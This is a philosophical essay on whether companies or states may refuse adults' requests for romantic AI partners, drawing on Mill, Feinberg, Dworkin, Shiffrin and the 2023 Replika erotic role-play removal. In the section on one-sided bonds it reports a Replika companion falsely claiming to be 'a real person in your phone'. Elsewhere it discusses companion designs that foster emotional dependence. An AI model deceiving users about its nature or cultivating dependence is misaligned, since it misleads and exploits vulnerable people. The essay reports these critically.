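# Autonomy and Paternalism When Adults Ask AI for Intimate Relationships

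## What adults ask of AI, and what paternalism means

An adult asks a chatbot to be their partner from now on. The adult has a job, lives alone and knows that the chatbot is software. They want it to remember what they tell it, ask about their day in the evening and talk to them as a lover would.

When an adult asks an AI for an intimate relationship, whether anyone may refuse the request for that adult's own good is a question about autonomy and paternalism. Autonomy is, roughly, a person's authority over their own life. Paternalism means limiting or overriding a person's choice for their own good. Philosophers developed most of this vocabulary while arguing about seat belts, dangerous drugs and medical treatment, and it applies less neatly to a conversation with a chatbot.

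### The roles people ask for

A relational role is a part in a user's personal life that the user asks an AI to play over time. The best-known example is the romantic partner. In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people in ongoing romantic relationships with conversational AI, all from one Chinese-language online community. Some of them also treated the AI as a friend, a companion or a pet. Some users want a spouse, which adds a vow and sometimes a ceremony. In 2024, a Spanish-Dutch artist married the holographic AI companion she had lived with for five years. Other users want a parent figure who gives the advice or approval they would want from a mother or father. Others want the AI to play a dead relative, and supply old messages and memories so that it can talk as that person did. These roles require different amounts of pretence. An AI friend can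 be openly artificial, but an AI playing a user's dead father has to sound like one particular man, who can no longer be consulted.

Some people bring such requests to companion apps like Replika, which are built and sold to fill a role such as friend or partner. Others bring them to general assistants like ChatGPT or Claude, which are chatbots built for many tasks.

Asking an AI to take on a lasting role is different from asking it for a single piece of erotica or fiction. Talker Research, a commercial pollster, found that 11% of 2,000 US adults had had a flirty or romantic conversation with an AI, but that could mean a single conversation rather than a relationship. Pang and colleagues describe people in lasting relationships as designing a persona, keeping daily rituals with it and grieving when a model update wipes its memory. The timing of a "no" therefore matters. Refusal means declining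 a role the AI has not yet taken on, and withdrawal means ending one the user already relies on. A company's rules could also permit explicit stories and forbid lasting romance, or the reverse.

### How many adults, and why

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, reported on 24 November 2026 that about two thirds of UK adults use AI chatbots, and that both adults and children turn to them for companionship (*Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots vs. two thirds of adults*). Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the adult figure as 64% over the previous six months. That figure includes every kind of chatbot use, so at most 64% of adults used chatbots for companionship in that period.

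The news report *Third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support, research reveals* describes a survey with a narrower question, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Of the 2,028 people in the UK surveyed, a third had used AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction, nearly one in ten did so weekly, and 4% did so daily. General assistants accounted for almost six in ten of these uses, so the adult with the opening request is quite likely to be talking to a product that wasn't designed as a partner. The category is still wide, since it includes people who wanted comfort after one bad day.

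US figures vary a great deal with the wording of the question. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 27% of internet-using US adults used AI socially in May 2026. The center counted anyone who had used a language model for "social, emotional and personal purposes", including advice on important life issues. Of these users, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, and another 15% called the relationship "more complicated" than that. The 31% works out to about 8% of all internet-using adults.

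Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026) reports that about half of US adults used chatbots, based on a February 2026 survey. The Next Web's (2026) account of the results says that no more than 10% of adults used them for emotional support and no more than 4% for companionship. Much of the gap between 4% and 27% probably comes from the word "companionship", which someone who confides in ChatGPT every week may not apply to themselves. Even 2% of US adults would be about five million people.

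Romance is rarer than friendship, though the evidence on it is thin. Verasight's *Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner* (2026) reports a poll of 1,000 US adults in which 8% thought they were likely to consider an AI partner and 92% thought they were unlikely to. The question was hypothetical, and the 8% represents about 80 people. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that one in ten UK adults aged 18 to 24 reported intimate or sexual interactions with an AI companion. People in this debate often cite a much higher figure, that about 40% of Replika's users describe their AI as a partner or spouse. Pang and colleagues repeat this 2023 figure from an earlier source, and it describes the customers of an app sold for that purpose.

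The reasons people give are mostly about being heard. In the Elon survey, 59% of the social users agreed that AI gives them the support they need, 39% agreed that it understands them better than most people do, and 39% had told it things they would not tell anyone else. Earlier research that Pang and colleagues review points to loneliness, curiosity and the low stakes, since a chatbot is available at any hour, does not reject anyone and needs no care in return. These are all users' own reports, and determining whether the habit does them good or harm over time requires controlled trials.

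### Who can say no

The model can refuse an adult's request for an intimate relationship during the conversation, or it can accept a smaller role, such as playing a lover in a story for one evening without promising to continue. The company can refuse such requests in advance by training the model to decline them, forbidding them in its terms of use or removing a feature. The state can prohibit such relationships by law, usually by restricting the company rather than the user.

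In practice these are hard to separate. A model's refusal often results from a choice by its maker, who may have had a regulator in mind. One woman whom Pang and colleagues interviewed, four months into a relationship with an AI partner, had "trembled" at the thought of losing him to "the edicts of the platform". She was speaking of company rules and legislation together. Some users avoid company rules by running open-source software with fewer restrictions on their own computers, and then only the model's training and the law restrict them.

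Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that the UK's Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that talks only with its user, does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and cannot generate pornography. If an adult asked such a chatbot for a lifelong romance, the Act would not apply to its reply. The Act could cover the same chatbot if the company added web search, though that feature has nothing to do with romance. The UK government is considering changes.

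### Autonomy, competence and voluntariness

Philosophers use "autonomy" in more than one way. Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher who argued at length against paternalism, treated it as a kind of sovereignty. On his view, as Malm (2005) sets it out, competent people have sovereignty over their voluntary conduct when it concerns only themselves. The state may not coerce them for their own good in such matters, however great the harm it would prevent or slight the coercion. Other writers treat autonomy as an ability that can grow or shrink, so they can accept a restriction now if it leaves the person more able to run their own life later. On Feinberg's view, the decision to have an AI partner belongs to the adult. On the other view, someone also has to ask how five years with that partner would affect the adult's capacity to make decisions.

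Competence is the ability to understand a choice, weigh it and decide. Adults are normally presumed competent, so anyone who wants to overrule an adult of sound mind has to justify doing so. With a child, the justification has to come from whoever wants to let the child decide. Asking an AI for an intimate relationship cannot by itself show that an adult lacks competence, since that would mean no competent adult could ever ask for one.

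Voluntariness is the degree to which a choice is free of ignorance, manipulation, compulsion and impaired judgement. *Liberty-Limiting Principles, Justifications for Law*, a set of university course notes, lists misinformation, neurosis and clouded judgement among the things that make conduct non-voluntary for Feinberg. A competent person can still make a choice that is not very voluntary. The adult here knows the chatbot is software, so they avoid the most obvious mistake, but they may not know that the company can change the chatbot's personality overnight, or they may be writing at three in the morning in the week after a funeral. Either circumstance would make their choice less voluntary, even though they are still competent.

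### Mill and the unsafe bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), the classic statement against paternalism, the English philosopher John Stuart Mill held that society may use power over a person against their will only to stop them from harming others. The person's own good, bodily or moral, is "not a sufficient warrant". Philosophers now call this the harm principle. In his essay *Paternalism*, the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin read it as two principles: preventing harm to others can justify compulsion, and a person's own good never can. Only the second applies when an adult asks for an AI partner and no one else stands to suffer. Under Mill's principle, other people may still reason with the adult, persuade them or even plead with them, but may not compel them.

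Mill tested the principle on a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an officer or a passer-by may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because he "does not desire to fall into the river". If a fall is possible but not certain, however, Mill thought only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others should warn him and let him go. Mill made exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to reflect.

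An adult who asks an AI to be their partner is like the person at Mill's second bridge, because harm is possible but not certain and a warning takes only a few lines of text. By Mill's rule, the adult should hear about the risk and then decide, unless they are in one of the states he excepts. One of these, "absorption", is hard to apply here because falling in love might qualify.

Two of Mill's other examples resemble the case of AI partners. He thought the state could require a warning label on poison without violating anyone's liberty, because a buyer "cannot wish not to know" what is in the bottle. He opposed banning the sale of alcohol, but he called the dealers' interest in promoting intemperance "a real evil" that justified restrictions on them. A company that earns more the longer its users talk to their AI partners has a similar interest.

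### Dworkin's three conditions

Mill did not define paternalism. Dworkin did, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. Someone, X, acts paternalistically towards someone else, Y, by doing or omitting some act when:

1. the act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. X has not got Y's consent;
3. X's only reason is a belief that this will make Y better off, or will serve Y's interests, values or good in some other way.

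Suppose a company's policy makes its chatbot decline to be an adult's partner. The second condition is easily met, since the adult asked for the opposite. The third is met if the company wrote the policy because it thought AI partners make people lonelier. If the company was afraid of lawsuits or bad publicity, the refusal may be timid or unkind, but it is not paternalistic. Companies tend to have several motives at once, and Dworkin wonders whether the word "only" in the third condition is too strict. He calls the first condition the trickiest, and it is tricky here too, because declining to play a part does not obviously interfere with anyone's liberty.

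### Feinberg's soft and hard paternalism

Feinberg divided paternalism by the quality of the choice it interferes with. Soft paternalism allows others to step in only when a choice is not sufficiently informed or voluntary, or to find out whether it is. Hard paternalism allows them to override even an informed and voluntary choice for the chooser's good. Feinberg accepted the soft kind and rejected the hard kind. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) quotes his conclusion that the state may prevent conduct that harms only the person who engages in it when that conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when the state needs to intervene temporarily to establish whether the conduct is voluntary.

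Some writers call Feinberg's position "weak" paternalism, but Dworkin's encyclopedia entry uses "weak" and "strong" for a different contrast. In Dworkin's sense, a weak paternalist corrects only a person's choice of means. If an adult wants an AI partner in order to feel less lonely, and the arrangement would leave them lonelier, a weak paternalist may object. A strong paternalist may object to the goal itself and hold that nobody should want a machine for a lover. Feinberg and Mill were also writing mainly about coercion by the law and, in Mill's case, by public opinion as well. Applying their terms to a company's policy or a chatbot's reply stretches them to what Dworkin calls "broad" paternalism, which concerns the actions of institutions and individuals as well as the state.

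Extended this way, Feinberg's division leads to two different replies to the opening request. A soft paternalist would have the chatbot check first. It might tell the adult that the company can alter or end the service, ask what they hope for and whether something has just happened in their life, and suggest waiting a day. If the adult still wanted a partner after that, soft paternalism would give no further reason to refuse. A hard paternalist could agree that the adult understood the risks and was choosing freely, and still have the chatbot refuse on the grounds that the relationship would be bad for them.

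## Is refusing an adult's request paternalism?

A company that refuses an adult's request for their own good can argue that it isn't being paternalistic, because Dworkin's first condition for paternalism requires an interference and turning down a request doesn't interfere with anything.

### Rob's car keys

In *Paternalism and Rights*, Groll (2018) describes two cases about Fatima, who is ruining her hearing by going to loud concerts without earplugs. In the first, her friend Rob hides her car keys so that she can't get to a concert. In the second, she can only get there in Rob's car, and he hides his own keys. Rob violates Fatima's property rights in the first case but not in the second, where the keys are his and she has no claim to them.

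A company that declines to provide an AI partner looks like the second Rob. It owns the model and has no obligation to provide anyone with a partner, and the adult can still try another app or another person. Similarly, turning down a date doesn't restrict anyone's liberty, even if the reason is "you'd be miserable with me". Groll suspects Feinberg would have said that the second Rob isn't interfering with Fatima, and so isn't being paternalistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar puzzle, in which a father who doubts one child's financial sense leaves that child's inheritance to a sibling to manage. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what liberty the child has lost.

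Feinberg's case against paternalism was about coercion by the state. Arneson (2005), in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, points out that Feinberg let governments set taxes partly for paternalistic reasons, such as taxing cigarettes to discourage smoking. As far as Arneson can see, Feinberg took no position on whether private actors may act on such reasons. So a company doesn't clearly break any of Feinberg's rules by refusing users for their own good.

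These arguments don't defend a legal ban against the charge of paternalism. If the state forbids every company to offer AI partners, the adult can't lawfully buy one anywhere, and it makes little difference that the law applies to companies. Dworkin calls this "impure" paternalism, in which the state restricts one group, such as cigarette makers, to protect another that has accepted the risk.

### Shiffrin's account

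Seana Shiffrin, an American legal philosopher, offered a definition in 2000 that doesn't depend on coercion. As Groll quotes it, A behaves paternalistically towards B, by acting or by failing to act, when A's behaviour:

1. aims to have or avoid an effect on B, or on the part of life where B's choices legitimately count;
2. puts A's judgement or agency in place of B's;
3. concerns B's own interests, or matters legitimately within B's control;
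4. rests on A's belief that A's judgement or agency in those matters is, or is likely to be, better than B's.

A chatbot's refusal can meet all four conditions. It does so when an adult has judged that an AI partner would suit their life, and the company thinks it knows better and acts on its own view of a matter that belongs to the adult. Shiffrin says that someone can stay within their own rights and still behave paternalistically if their sole motive is disrespect for another person's agency over that person's own affairs. So the company's ownership of the model doesn't settle whether the refusal is paternalistic.

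Shiffrin also drops the requirement that A means well. A company that doesn't care about its users' happiness might refuse to provide AI lovers because it thinks anyone who wants one is too foolish to know their own mind. That refusal is paternalistic on Shiffrin's definition, but on Dworkin's it is insulting without being paternalistic.

A company can dispute the third condition. An adult's love life is theirs to run, but what a company sells and what it trains its model to do are partly the company's affairs. Shiffrin accepts that people may decline to take part in someone else's plan for reasons of their own. Her main example is a court that refuses to enforce a grossly unfair contract. The usual explanation is that the court is saving the weaker party from a bad bargain, which is paternalistic, but Shiffrin thinks the court is declining to help one person exploit another. Groll similarly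 concedes that Rob's hiding his keys may not be paternalistic if his main worry is contributing to Fatima's deafness.

One way to tell the two motives apart is to suppose that another friend offers Fatima a lift. Rob has failed if he wanted to protect her ears, but not if he only wanted no part in it. Likewise, a company that just doesn't want to make money from lonely people has no reason to feel thwarted when a user finds an AI partner elsewhere. A company that would feel thwarted was probably trying to manage the user's life. It is less clear how to apply the test to the model, since nobody knows whether a language model has interests that playing the role could go against.

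Groll goes further than Shiffrin. He proposes that competent adults have an exclusive right to act solely, or overridingly, for their own good. Other people may do so only with permission, which is often tacit, as with gifts and surprise parties. On this view Rob wrongs Fatima in both stories, though the wrong can be outweighed. Groll admits that a full defence would have to explain where this right comes from.

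Groll thinks intimate partners give each other broad permission to look after one another. An adult with an AI partner might therefore have authorised it to nag them about sleep, or about ringing their sister. A chatbot that turns down the role at the first request has no such permission, so on his view, oddly, it has less standing to act for the adult's good than one that accepts.

### When there are few places to go

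The second Rob is the only person with a car, which matters because "You can go elsewhere" is a weak answer to someone who has no other option.

An adult whom one AI refuses can currently turn to others. In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, Lange (2026) lists Replika, Character.AI, Nomi, CHAI and Talkie as major platforms and notes that xAI introduced companion personas on its chatbot Grok in 2025. Shevlin points out in *All too human?* that the open-source companions hobbyists build have fewer safeguards and get less scrutiny. Adults whom the large companies refuse for their own good may therefore end up using something riskier, which is a practical objection to refusing even if one accepts the paternalist's aim.

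Suppose instead that three or four companies supplied nearly everyone and all adopted the same rule. On Dworkin's definition, this could turn a harmless refusal into an interference, because the adult would lose the option itself and not just one seller of it. On Shiffrin's definition, it would still depend on the reasons for refusing. Four companies that each decline for reasons of their own aren't paternalistic, even if the adult has no more access than under a ban. But the companies should have to justify more. A small firm can reasonably say "we don't make that", but a few firms that together decide whether millions of adults can have something should give reasons those adults can examine and dispute. A single firm should do the same for a user who already has a companion there, because no competitor sells that companion. Withdrawing a companion is therefore different from refusing to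 provide one, as Replika's users discovered in 2023.

### The case for saying yes

If a refusal can be paternalistic, what the adult loses matters. The liberal answer starts with Mill, who thought a person's own way of arranging their life was best "because it is his own mode", not because it was best in itself. On this argument, an AI partner doesn't have to be good for the adult, any more than a marriage does.

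*Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), a study of people with AI partners, found that some were exclusive with one AI, some had several, and some also had a human partner. In some cases, several people were romantically involved with the same AI character at once. Anyone who decides which of these arrangements to permit is making the kind of judgement about other people's private lives that liberals have long tried to stop the state from making.

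Privacy is another reason for others to keep out of the adult's decision. Participants in the study felt safe telling their AI partners things because the replies were caring and nonjudgmental. A rule against romance would require someone, or some software, to examine such conversations for signs of it. But even without such a rule, these conversations usually pass through a company's servers, so they are less private than they feel.

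In *In Defense of Chatbot Romance* (2023), Kaj Sotala, who was working for a company that made coaching chatbots, accepts that it matters whether these relationships are good for people and argues that they often would be. The objection he finds most reasonable is that people will settle for a chatbot, feel better than they would alone, and end up worse off than if they had found a human partner.

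His first reply is that the objection compares the chatbot with the wrong alternative. For people who have given up on dating after years of bad luck, or who keep ending up with abusive partners, the realistic alternative may be loneliness or mistreatment. He also doubts that loneliness drives people to look for love. It can make dating seem hopeless, and desperation tends to put others off, so someone whose worst loneliness has eased might find rejection less frightening and try again. He compares emotional needs to hunger, because a starving person can think only about food and has to eat before getting on with other things.

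The comparison also works against him, since a person who has eaten may stop shopping for food. Sotala's best evidence that chatbots can help human relationships is a news story about a married man, Scott, who said his Replika companion's unconditional support made him want to treat his wife the same way. One man's account can show that this happens, but not how often. Sotala wrote in early 2023, before anyone had run long trials, and much of his disagreement with his critics is about what such trials would find.

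He responds more convincingly to the complaint that the support isn't real because the chatbot understands nothing. He says much of the value of a good listener comes from putting one's own thoughts into words. People benefit from keeping a journal and from Internal Family Systems, a therapy in which they learn to give themselves the understanding they lacked as children. Neither requires another person to understand them. He also suggests that "romantic partner" may be the wrong category. Novelists marry and have children while also living with characters who seem to have minds of their own. Philip Pullman, for example, has described negotiating with one of his characters to get her to spend time in a cave.

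Even if Sotala is right that adults have good reason to want AI partners and that others have little reason to stop them, it doesn't follow that any particular company must supply one. A liberal can think the state would be wrong to ban AI partners and also that a firm may choose to make only a coding assistant.

### Conly and the argument from error

The discussion so far has given a great deal of weight to the adult's free and informed choice. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the American philosopher Sarah Conly argues that such choices get too much weight. She draws on behavioural economics and social psychology to argue that people reason so badly that their choices often defeat their own goals. She concludes that in many cases they would get more of what they want if the government stopped them from acting on their decisions.

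Conly's paternalism is hard in Feinberg's sense but weak in Dworkin's, because it aims to serve the person's own ends. She would allow a restriction only if the conduct really works against the person's long-term goals and the restriction is effective, has benefits that outweigh its drawbacks, and is the most efficient way to prevent the conduct.

A rule against AI partners has difficulty meeting the first requirement. Lawmakers who require seat belts can assume that nearly everyone in a car wants to survive the journey, but people want much more varied things from love. An adult who hopes to marry and have children may make that less likely by spending every evening with a chatbot, while an 80-year-old widower who wants company in the evening may have no goal that the chatbot interferes with. A general ban treats them alike, and a chatbot would need a good deal of information about each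 of them to tell them apart.

In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein gives the reply of those who prefer nudges, which change how choices are presented without forbidding any. They ask why anyone should take away people's freedom when those who reject a nudge may have good reasons and may know best how to live. Sunstein accepts that very strong evidence might justify a mandate or a ban, and mentions trans fats and seat belts. Both views therefore depend heavily on evidence. To justify refusing AI partners to all adults, someone would need evidence of serious harm to people living very different lives, and a reason to think that a milder measure, such as a reminder after two hours of conversation, wouldn't be enough.

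### Choices made in loneliness

A different challenge concerns how the adult came to want an AI partner. In a 2000 essay collection, the philosophers Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar grouped several views under the name "relational autonomy". On these views, people develop and exercise the capacity to govern themselves through their relationships with others. Parents, friends and lovers teach a person to trust their own judgement and to defend it. Domination or isolation can weaken that ability, even when nobody forbids the person anything.

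An AI partner could strengthen or weaken an adult's autonomy. One that always agrees gives the adult no practice in keeping to a view when someone disagrees. But an adult who has spent ten years with a contemptuous spouse might recover some confidence by talking to something that takes their opinions seriously. Relational autonomy gives others a reason to care which is happening. *Relational Autonomy and the Social Dynamics of Paternalism* (Christman, 2014) applies the approach to paternalism. If good relationships are necessary for autonomy, lonely people will tend to have less of it, and a careless reader could conclude that they have less right to decide for themselves. The people most likely to ask for an AI partner would then have the least say over whether they got one. Relational autonomy seems a better argument for giving isolated adults more human company than for taking the chatbot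 away.

A related worry is that loneliness has shaped the preference itself. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster called this an adaptive preference, and his example was the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. An adult who says "I don't want a human partner any more" may have stopped wanting what they came to think they couldn't have. Elster distinguished this unconscious change from deliberately training oneself to want what is available.

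Suppose an adult came to prefer a chatbot because they couldn't find a human partner, like the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. If the chatbot refuses, they have neither the human partner they gave up on nor the artificial one they now want. Everyone's preferences adapt to some extent. People take up walking when their knees can't cope with running, and nobody thinks this entitles others to stop them from walking. Adaptation is a good reason to ask the adult whether they would still want the chatbot if dating had gone better. If they say yes, the suspicion that they are only settling for it is considerably weaker. Saying no would show what they have lost, but they might still reasonably want the chatbot.

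### A bond with nobody on the other side

Many people are uneasy about AI partners because the love goes only one way. In most accounts of friendship and romance, each person tries to meet the other's needs. *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (2025), by Reinecke, Earp and three co-authors, assumes that current AI has no needs or welfare to look after. If so, the user can act in caring ways toward an AI partner but can't benefit it.

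Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) argue in *Missing the human in AI* that apps like Replika risk dehumanising users by inviting emotional engagement where reciprocity is "structurally impossible". In September 2023 all three used the free version of Replika for about two weeks and kept journals. One chatbot insisted that it was "a real person in your phone", then conceded that it was a digital being with emotions. Another proposed activities it couldn't take part in and would not call this lying. The researchers knew how language models work but still caught themselves wondering what the chatbot meant by a remark.

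Two weeks of three sceptical academics using one app is weak evidence for a conclusion about human dignity. The journals are better evidence that a commercial companion made false claims about itself, and that knowing they were false didn't fully protect its users. This mostly supports an objection to deception rather than to one-sided relationships. People value many one-sided attachments, including to infants who can't yet return their care and to the dead. An adult who knows that the AI feels nothing for them and still wants the relationship is missing something but hasn't been deceived.

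It is unclear how many users sincerely believe that an AI loves them. Shevlin distinguishes sincere attributions of feeling from "ironic" ones, like those of a reader who says a fictional character is jealous. Someone who sincerely believes that Replika loves them may be more likely to neglect their friends for it than someone who treats it as an interactive game. Shevlin thinks many users lean towards sincere attributions, and cites Replika users who described a feature's removal as the loss of a person. That evidence is ambiguous, because people also grieve for characters in cancelled television series. Shevlin also cites a study by Colombatto and Fleming, in which two thirds of respondents agreed at least partly that ChatGPT was "an experiencer". Someone could partly agree with that without believing that ChatGPT loves them. Shevlin thinks it highly unlikely that existing systems are conscious,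 but notes that the science of consciousness is too unsettled to make this certain.

Lange argues that a soft paternalist can't solve the problem just by telling the user the truth and letting them choose, because false belief isn't the whole problem. In a human friendship, no outsider can rewrite how one of the friends behaves, or replace one of them while the friendship carries on. Even parents who employ a nanny control her duties but not her temperament. The company behind an AI companion can change its behavior and temperament, or replace it, overnight, and the user has nobody in the conversation to hold responsible. Lange compares this to Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano supplies the words Christian uses to woo Roxane. Telling Roxane would correct her beliefs, but it wouldn't make Christian answerable for Cyrano's words.

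Lange thinks it is wrong to design a product to make people expect commitment while keeping a power that makes commitment impossible. A financial adviser who builds a client's trust for months and then points to a disclaimer does something similar. Lange says that users who know the companion is an AI still form these expectations because the design encourages them to. That claim is partly empirical, and some adults may be capable of loving something they know could change next month, as people love partners who may be posted overseas.

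Lange's argument also has limited bearing on refusal. He calls the wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against the design but other considerations can outweigh it, and he doesn't require companies to keep companions running forever. A company could avoid the wrong by refusing the role, or reduce it by promising less and protecting users better when things change. The argument applies most strongly to apps designed to create attachment. An adult who brings the idea to a general assistant unprompted formed the wish without being led to it by the design, though an assistant that accepts and then behaves like a devoted husband will soon encourage the same expectations.

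### A minimum standard

The most developed attempt to say which relationships with AI are acceptable comes largely from researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, who have a professional interest in the answer. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, in *The Code That Binds Us* (2024), start with values that appropriate human relationships respect. They choose four:

- **Benefit.** A relationship whose burdens consistently outweigh its benefits is presumptively inappropriate, though it needn't produce benefits all the time.
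- **Flourishing.** The relationship should leave people room to grow into the kind of person they want to be.
- **Autonomy.** People should act on motives of their own. Valid consent requires the capacity to decide, freedom from control by others, and enough relevant information.
- **Care.** Whoever holds more power should attend and respond to the needs of whoever depends on them.

They use these values to rule relationships out, without describing an ideal one. An earlier version of the work, *Appropriate Relationships* (Manzini, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024), explains that users may reasonably disagree about what a good relationship with an AI would be, so the standard should leave them room to explore. An AI partner isn't inappropriate under this standard merely because it is a partner.

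This can happen in several ways. One is what Manzini and colleagues call a "frictionless" relationship, in which the AI never disagrees and has no bad moods or difficult relatives. The user may stop questioning their own assumptions, or begin to expect the same ease from people. This is the best answer to Sotala's optimism about learning from a supportive listener, though both are predictions. Manzini and colleagues don't require anyone to pursue self-improvement, and they note that we don't require it of human friendships.

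They worry more about emotional dependence. A user who finds it very hard to part with an assistant is less able to make free decisions about it, and whoever controls the assistant could exploit this. People also depend on one another, but unlike an AI, a human partner can be hurt or shamed by the other's anger. They recommend that developers avoid designing assistants to create dependence, for instance by having an assistant suggest that it missed the user. Developers should also look for ways to measure dependence and revisit consent over time, since users accepting the terms of service can't foresee what the assistant will mean to them a year later. None of this means a developer should refuse a competent adult. It does imply that a company that can't meet these conditions shouldn't offer the role, and manipulative design in companion apps is one way a company can fail to meet them.

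### What would the user endorse?

Manzini and colleagues also contrast what people choose with what they would choose on reflection. Reflective endorsement means that a person would approve of a reliance or habit after thinking it over clearly with the facts in view. An app can easily record that someone talks to their AI partner for three hours every night, but it can't so easily determine whether that person would endorse the habit on reflection.

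The test is attractive because it uses the adult's own values. It can also support a relationship with an AI partner. A man passes if he has considered the matter for months, knows the company may alter the chatbot and still thinks it makes his evenings better. A woman who says every morning that she wishes she had gone to bed instead probably does not pass, even though her behaviour looks the same as his in the company's data. Anthropic has adopted a version of the test for Claude.

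This test is weak because someone has to guess what the user would want on reflection. If asked, a person who depends on a companion may defend the dependence, particularly if the companion is the one asking. Inferring the answer from past behaviour relies on the same choices that the test was meant to improve on. The remaining method is to imagine a wiser version of the user, and people who do this tend to imagine someone who agrees with them. A developer who finds AI romance sad will suppose that the reflective user would give it up, while one whose revenue depends on it will suppose that the user would keep subscribing.

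Shiffrin's objection then applies again. If the company overrides what the adult says because of what a better-informed adult would say, it substitutes its own judgement for the adult's, however respectfully it describes doing so. The test is safer as a question for the adult to answer, preferably when calm and more than once. Adults could also set terms beforehand, such as asking the companion to end conversations at midnight or to check every few months whether they are still happy with the arrangement. A companion that later holds them to those terms has the permission that Groll requires.

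### Reasons that aren't about the user

Some objections to AI partners don't depend on the user's good, so they aren't paternalistic under Dworkin's definition and need separate treatment.

To avoid deceiving people, a company may refuse to let its model claim to be human, or profess a love the company has no reason to think the model feels. This limits how the model plays a partner more than whether it may play one. An openly artificial partner, in a fiction the adult has asked for and understands, needn't deceive anyone, so a company that cites honesty but forbids even that must have another reason too.

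Harm to others is another reason to refuse, and under Mill's principle it can justify compulsion. Some cases are fairly clear. Shevlin describes companions modelled on real people, living or dead. An adult who asks a chatbot to play their former girlfriend is using someone who hasn't agreed to it, and she could reasonably object even if the adult is happy.

Effects on society at large are harder to assess. A reader commenting on Sotala's essay *In Defense of Chatbot Romance* predicted that as chatbots became more convincing, fewer people would look for human partners, leaving a smaller pool for those who still wanted one. That might well be bad for them, but no one is obliged to be available for dating. People who prefer to stay single or who enter monasteries also shrink the pool, and no one proposes to stop them. A government worried about the trend could spend money on making it easier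 to meet people before it considered forbidding adults from having relationships with chatbots.

Finally, some people think it is degrading to love a machine. They may mean that such love corrupts the adult's character and leaves them worse off, which is moral paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms. Or they may mean that the practice is wrong whether or not it damages anyone, which the encyclopedia classes as legal moralism once someone proposes to enforce it by law. Dworkin's example of legal moralism is a ban on dwarf tossing, a bar-room contest in which the person thrown is paid, wears a helmet and has agreed to take part. A legislator who wants to ban AI partners as wrong in themselves would have to defend that moral claim, which evidence about loneliness couldn't establish.

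## Replika removes erotic role-play and partly restores it, 2023

In February 2023 Luka, the US company behind Replika, blocked erotic role-play with its AI companions. Users could still talk to the companions they had named, but could no longer have sexual exchanges with them. In late March Luka restored the feature only for customers who had joined before February.

### What Luka sold and took away

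According to an official order quoted in *Italian DPA Clamps Down on 'Replika', An AI Conversational Agent*, Replika's users could set up their "virtual friend" as a friend, partner or mentor. *Replika in the Metaverse*, a paper from December 2022, notes that the paid version unlocked the app's romantic and erotic features. Luka, the company behind Replika, made about $2 million a month from bonus features and marketed the app as good for emotional well-being, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*. So someone with a Replika husband had chosen a role the company sold, rather than talking a reluctant chatbot into it.

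Some of these users had rearranged their lives around the app. In New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams*, Denise Valenciano, a 30-year-old woman in San Diego, said she left her boyfriend within two months of downloading Replika. She called herself "happily retired from human relationships" and said the AI had helped her break free of a lifetime of toxic ones.

On 2 February 2023, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order provisionally barring Luka from processing the personal data of users in Italy, effective when Luka received it. Because a chatbot can't answer a message without processing it, the order amounted to a block on the app. According to its later decision, the Garante suspected Luka of breaching five articles of the EU's data protection regulation, on matters such as lawful processing, children's consent and sensitive data. The Garante also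 said that by intervening in people's moods, the app could increase the risks for anyone still developing or "in a state of emotional fragility". Replika had no mechanism for checking ages, and a minor can't sign the contract on which Luka might have based its use of the data.

The order applied to data from Italy and didn't require Luka to end erotic role-play for adults in other countries, but Luka removed the feature everywhere without announcing it. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the removal to outside regulatory or legal pressure, which fits the timing. Startup Daily reported that neither Replika nor its parent company had yet responded to the Italian ruling or to claims that the features were gone, though a post on an unofficial Reddit forum, apparently from the Replika team, indicated that they weren't coming back.

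If Luka was only protecting itself from regulators, the removal wasn't paternalistic on Dworkin's definition. Customers lost the same thing whatever the motive, so they could object to the removal without calling it paternalistic.

Many users described the loss as a bereavement or a breakup. Those quoted by Lange called their companions "cold", "distant" and "a different person". A forum moderator posted a message acknowledging anger, grief and despair, with links to support that included Reddit's suicide-prevention forum. The Debrief's *she was and is pregnant with my babies* describes a later study of written responses from 29 people who used Replika's romantic partner mode. Some had role-played weddings and pregnancies, and some described emotional breakdowns when an update changed how their partners behaved. The youngest respondent was 16, so the Garante had reason to ask about age checks.

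In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million. According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, the Garante found that until 2 February 2023 Luka had identified no legal basis for processing users' data, and that its privacy policy was inadequate in several respects. PYMNTS, a trade publication, reported that the Garante also found a lack of effective age checks. None of these findings concerns offering erotic companions to adults or withdrawing them. In its press release, the Garante announced a separate inquiry into how Luka had trained its model and noted that a court challenge to the decision was pending.

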